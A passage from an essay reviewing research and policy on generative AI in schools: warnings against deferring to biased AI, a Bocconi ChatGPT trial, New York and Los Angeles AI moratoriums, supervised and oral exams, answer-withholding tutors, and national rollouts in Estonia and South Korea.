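In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. But in the third, with 243 people, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who had seen it misclassified 32% of the misleading samples, compared with 35% for people who hadn't. A group working without AI misclassified 4%.

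After the AI was turned off, the warned group's error rate fell to 15% and the unwarned group's to 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people avoid repeating the AI's bias in their own decisions, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other either, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

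Participants only had to see which colour was more common, so they didn't lack the knowledge to do the task. In the third experiment, more than four-fifths of those with the AI said they had noticed it making errors, yet they still followed it on about a third of the misleading samples. Warnings are very easy to give, and in the first experiment they didn't lead people to reject good advice, which would matter a great deal with a more accurate AI. But the third experiment suggests that schools shouldn't rely on warnings.

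### Reasoning lessons and ChatGPT at Bocconi

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning training and AI, separately and together. In November 2025, 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University spent part of a class writing a recommendation of up to 180 words on how to get former students to notice and use the university's shop. Some first played a training game about cause and effect, some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some had both, and some had neither.

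Trained markers scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 on how well they would increase awareness and use of the shop. Students with neither ChatGPT nor the reasoning training averaged an estimated 2.09, and access to ChatGPT added 0.86. The reasoning training added nothing to the score, but students who received it explained more often why an idea should work (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and when it might fail (by about 0.85), and their ideas differed more from other students'. Students who also had ChatGPT kept these gains.

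This is encouraging, because students might have ignored what they had just learned and copied the chatbot's answer. But they had finished the training only minutes earlier, and the researchers had asked them to use it. Willingham would expect people to apply a strategy they had just practised to a suitable problem. The trial didn't test whether students would still use the strategy a month later, or whether it helped them catch a wrong answer. The researchers also assigned whole classes, only 13 in total, to the conditions, so differences between classes could have affected the results.

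OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took part in the research. Two of the paper's authors work there, a third worked there while contributing, and a fourth was a paid contractor. According to MediaLaws' *Training the Mind in the Age of Machines*, Bocconi had also signed a two-year agreement with OpenAI to give its students and staff free access to ChatGPT. The paper says the trial can't show whether students learned anything or merely obtained better output. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), however, says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". The trial can't support that claim because it didn't track how students used the chatbot.

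Markers gave lower scores to recommendations that included reasons an idea should work or conditions under which it might fail, and to those that departed from the usual answers. A school that marks only the finished answer may therefore reward students for using AI and penalise the kind of thinking it wants to protect.

### Keeping AI out of the classroom

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announces a one-year moratorium for nearly 600,000 New York children, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade (age 13 or 14). High school students get two 45-minute lessons on AI, and up to 50,000 of them can join supervised pilots. In one pilot, a maths program coaches students through problems for at most 20 minutes a week.

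New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* argues that generative AI can make it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do, and that in younger grades it can get in the way of human contact and hands-on learning. Teachers may still use it to plan lessons but not to grade work. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need.

Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive. The district says the restrictions will last while it reviews how students should use AI and what safeguards they need.

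Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months they were moving towards more permissive policies (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). This time, organised groups of parents and teachers are likely to resist a reversal.

Enforcing such a ban is hard. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says generative AI is now part of so many products that schools can't simply switch it off. It appears in presentation software, translation tools and Google's search results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in those results, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls this a lazy argument for not trying. She has a point, since blocking tools that write whole essays still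 helps even if students see a few AI summaries.

The ban has a bigger gap at home. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that Los Angeles cannot stop students from doing schoolwork with AI on their own devices unless they sign in with a school account. The ban therefore most restricts students who have only a school laptop. Those students may be better off without chatbots if their classmates use them mainly to copy answers. But if classmates use them to explain things that nobody at home can explain, the ban takes away a tutor from the students who most need one.

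The restrictions mainly protect students' competence and the parts of education that depend on other people. They do less to prevent deference to AI, because students who can't use it at school get no practice judging it there, and many will use it at home anyway.

Nobody yet knows how the bans will affect learning. New York's review is due in April 2027, but the city restricted every grade up to the eighth at once, so it has no similar group of unrestricted pupils for comparison. Introducing the rule in randomly chosen schools first would have given a much clearer answer. Other cities may act before the effects are known. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

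### Teaching the skill first

A less drastic policy is to decide when students should start using AI for each kind of work. *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026), a review of research and policy, recommends that students build independent thinking and basic skills first without generative AI, then with AI designed for education, and only then with general-purpose chatbots.

Schools can teach students some of a subject before they use AI much for it. Checking AI output takes knowledge, and this is the most direct way to give students some of it in advance. It protects their competence first and prepares them to judge better, later on, when to rely on AI. Schools did much the same with calculators, though research on calculators can't show how well the approach will work with chatbots.

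The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a similar proposal for training doctors, in which trainees first become competent without AI, then learn how sceptical to be of it, and then use it under supervision. One of its aims is to prevent "mis-skilling", in which a trainee accepts an AI's mistake and remembers it as fact. The proposal draws on learning theory and research outside medicine because there is no direct evidence from medical training.

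It's difficult to say when the first stage should end. A teacher can tell when a child knows her multiplication tables, but there is no clear point at which a student has finished learning to write. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, would delay AI for complex tasks until the later years of schooling. They worry even about uses that many schools consider responsible, such as asking AI for ideas or for an explanation of a difficult concept, because students may need to practise working these out themselves. The Middlebury experiment is evidence against this worry about explanations, but its participants were undergraduates who had already spent years learning without AI, so their success is compatible with the OECD's order.

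A strict sequence also disadvantages children with less help at home. A ten-year-old whose parents can't help with fractions would have to wait years to use a chatbot that could explain them, while a classmate could ask her mother. A school could reduce this unfairness by running homework clubs or by letting pupils use AI for explanations while a teacher is in the room.

Making students attempt each task before they use AI is a smaller version of the same idea. The Stanford review found that this rule produced no significant benefit for college students, so schools shouldn't assume that delaying AI use will always help.

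### Supervised writing and oral exams

In a 2024 OECD survey, 72% of lower secondary teachers believed that AI could harm academic integrity by letting students pass off work as their own. Markers have trouble noticing when this happens. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised psychology exams at a British university under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher marks than real students' work.

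Software that claims to detect AI text can also do harm. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Detectors may have improved since, but a student who wrote her own essay still has no easy way to prove it.

If students write under supervision, by hand or on a locked-down computer, teachers know whose work they are marking and don't need to detect AI use. In an oral exam, teachers can also ask why a student chose one explanation over another. A student who has memorised a chatbot's answer will usually struggle with the follow-up questions.

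These methods mainly restore the value of certificates, which is only part of education's purpose. They may also help competence, because students who expect to be examined without AI have a reason to practise without it. They won't necessarily make students better at judging AI output unless the exam includes some. For example, an examiner could give each student an AI-written answer and ask which parts to trust and why.

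Giving 180 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes 45 hours, not counting the time to plan questions or mark disputed cases. Oral exams can also disadvantage students who are anxious, have a speech impairment or are still learning the language. Timed writing is limited too, because students can't research and revise a long essay in two hours. A university might reasonably keep some long assignments and let students use AI on them, but base most of the grade on supervised work.

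Supervised classroom work can make assessment fairer by reducing the advantage of students whose parents rewrite their coursework or pay a tutor to improve it, as some did long before chatbots. Those students may still arrive better prepared.

### Tutors that withhold answers

Schools can also change the AI students use. The tutor version in the Turkish experiment gave hints and largely avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now offer learning modes that also favour guiding questions. These tutors aim to protect students' competence by leaving them some of the work. They are less effective against deference, because a student who never gets the full answer may still accept every hint without thinking.

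Maier and colleagues' review of earlier research identifies two drawbacks of AI tutors that withhold answers. They can demotivate weaker students and make them rely on the system more, and students may get round the restriction by using an ordinary chatbot. Such tutors therefore work best in a supervised classroom rather than at home, where a frustrated student can switch to another chatbot.

The OECD's Outlook says that AI tools designed for education, unlike general chatbots, tend to produce sustained improvements in learning. The OECD wants governments to encourage companies to develop these tools with teachers and test them rigorously. The Stanford review, published later the same year, found that AI tutors and hints were often no better than ordinary teaching materials. This finding seems to support the OECD's call for testing more than its optimism, so schools should compare a new AI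 tutor with a good worksheet before buying it.

Schools could also give the AI to the tutor instead of the pupil. The OECD mentions a study in which less experienced human tutors used better strategies when an AI gave them suggestions, and their pupils mastered more maths. This is probably Stanford's 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, in which pupils of lower-rated tutors were nine percentage points more likely to master a topic if the tutor had the AI. The pupil still works with a person, who knows more maths than the pupil and decides whether the AI's suggestions are any good.

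### Giving every student AI

Some governments have gone in the opposite direction from New York. Estonia's AI Leap programme set out to give about 20,000 upper secondary students access to AI tools from autumn 2025 and to train their teachers. The main arguments for this approach are that students will use AI anyway, so they should learn to use it well, and that otherwise the best tools will go to families who can pay for them. The OECD also asks governments to make sure all students and teachers have the devices, connections and training they need to benefit from AI.

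A school that supplies a chatbot makes access fairer, but this alone doesn't make students less deferential to AI or better at using it. Students may even trust the chatbot more, since they could reasonably assume that their school has checked it. The weakest Middlebury students gained almost nothing from the same chatbot their classmates used, so teachers may have to give extra help to students who use it badly.

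South Korea shows how quickly a national programme can go wrong. In March 2025 it introduced digital textbooks that used AI to adapt exercises to each pupil. By August, after complaints about errors, privacy and extra work for teachers, parliament had stripped them of their status as official textbooks and let schools choose whether to use them. These weren't general chatbots, and we can learn little from a troubled launch about whether pupils would eventually have learned more. But publishers and schools had already spent a great deal of money that a trial in a few dozen schools could have saved.
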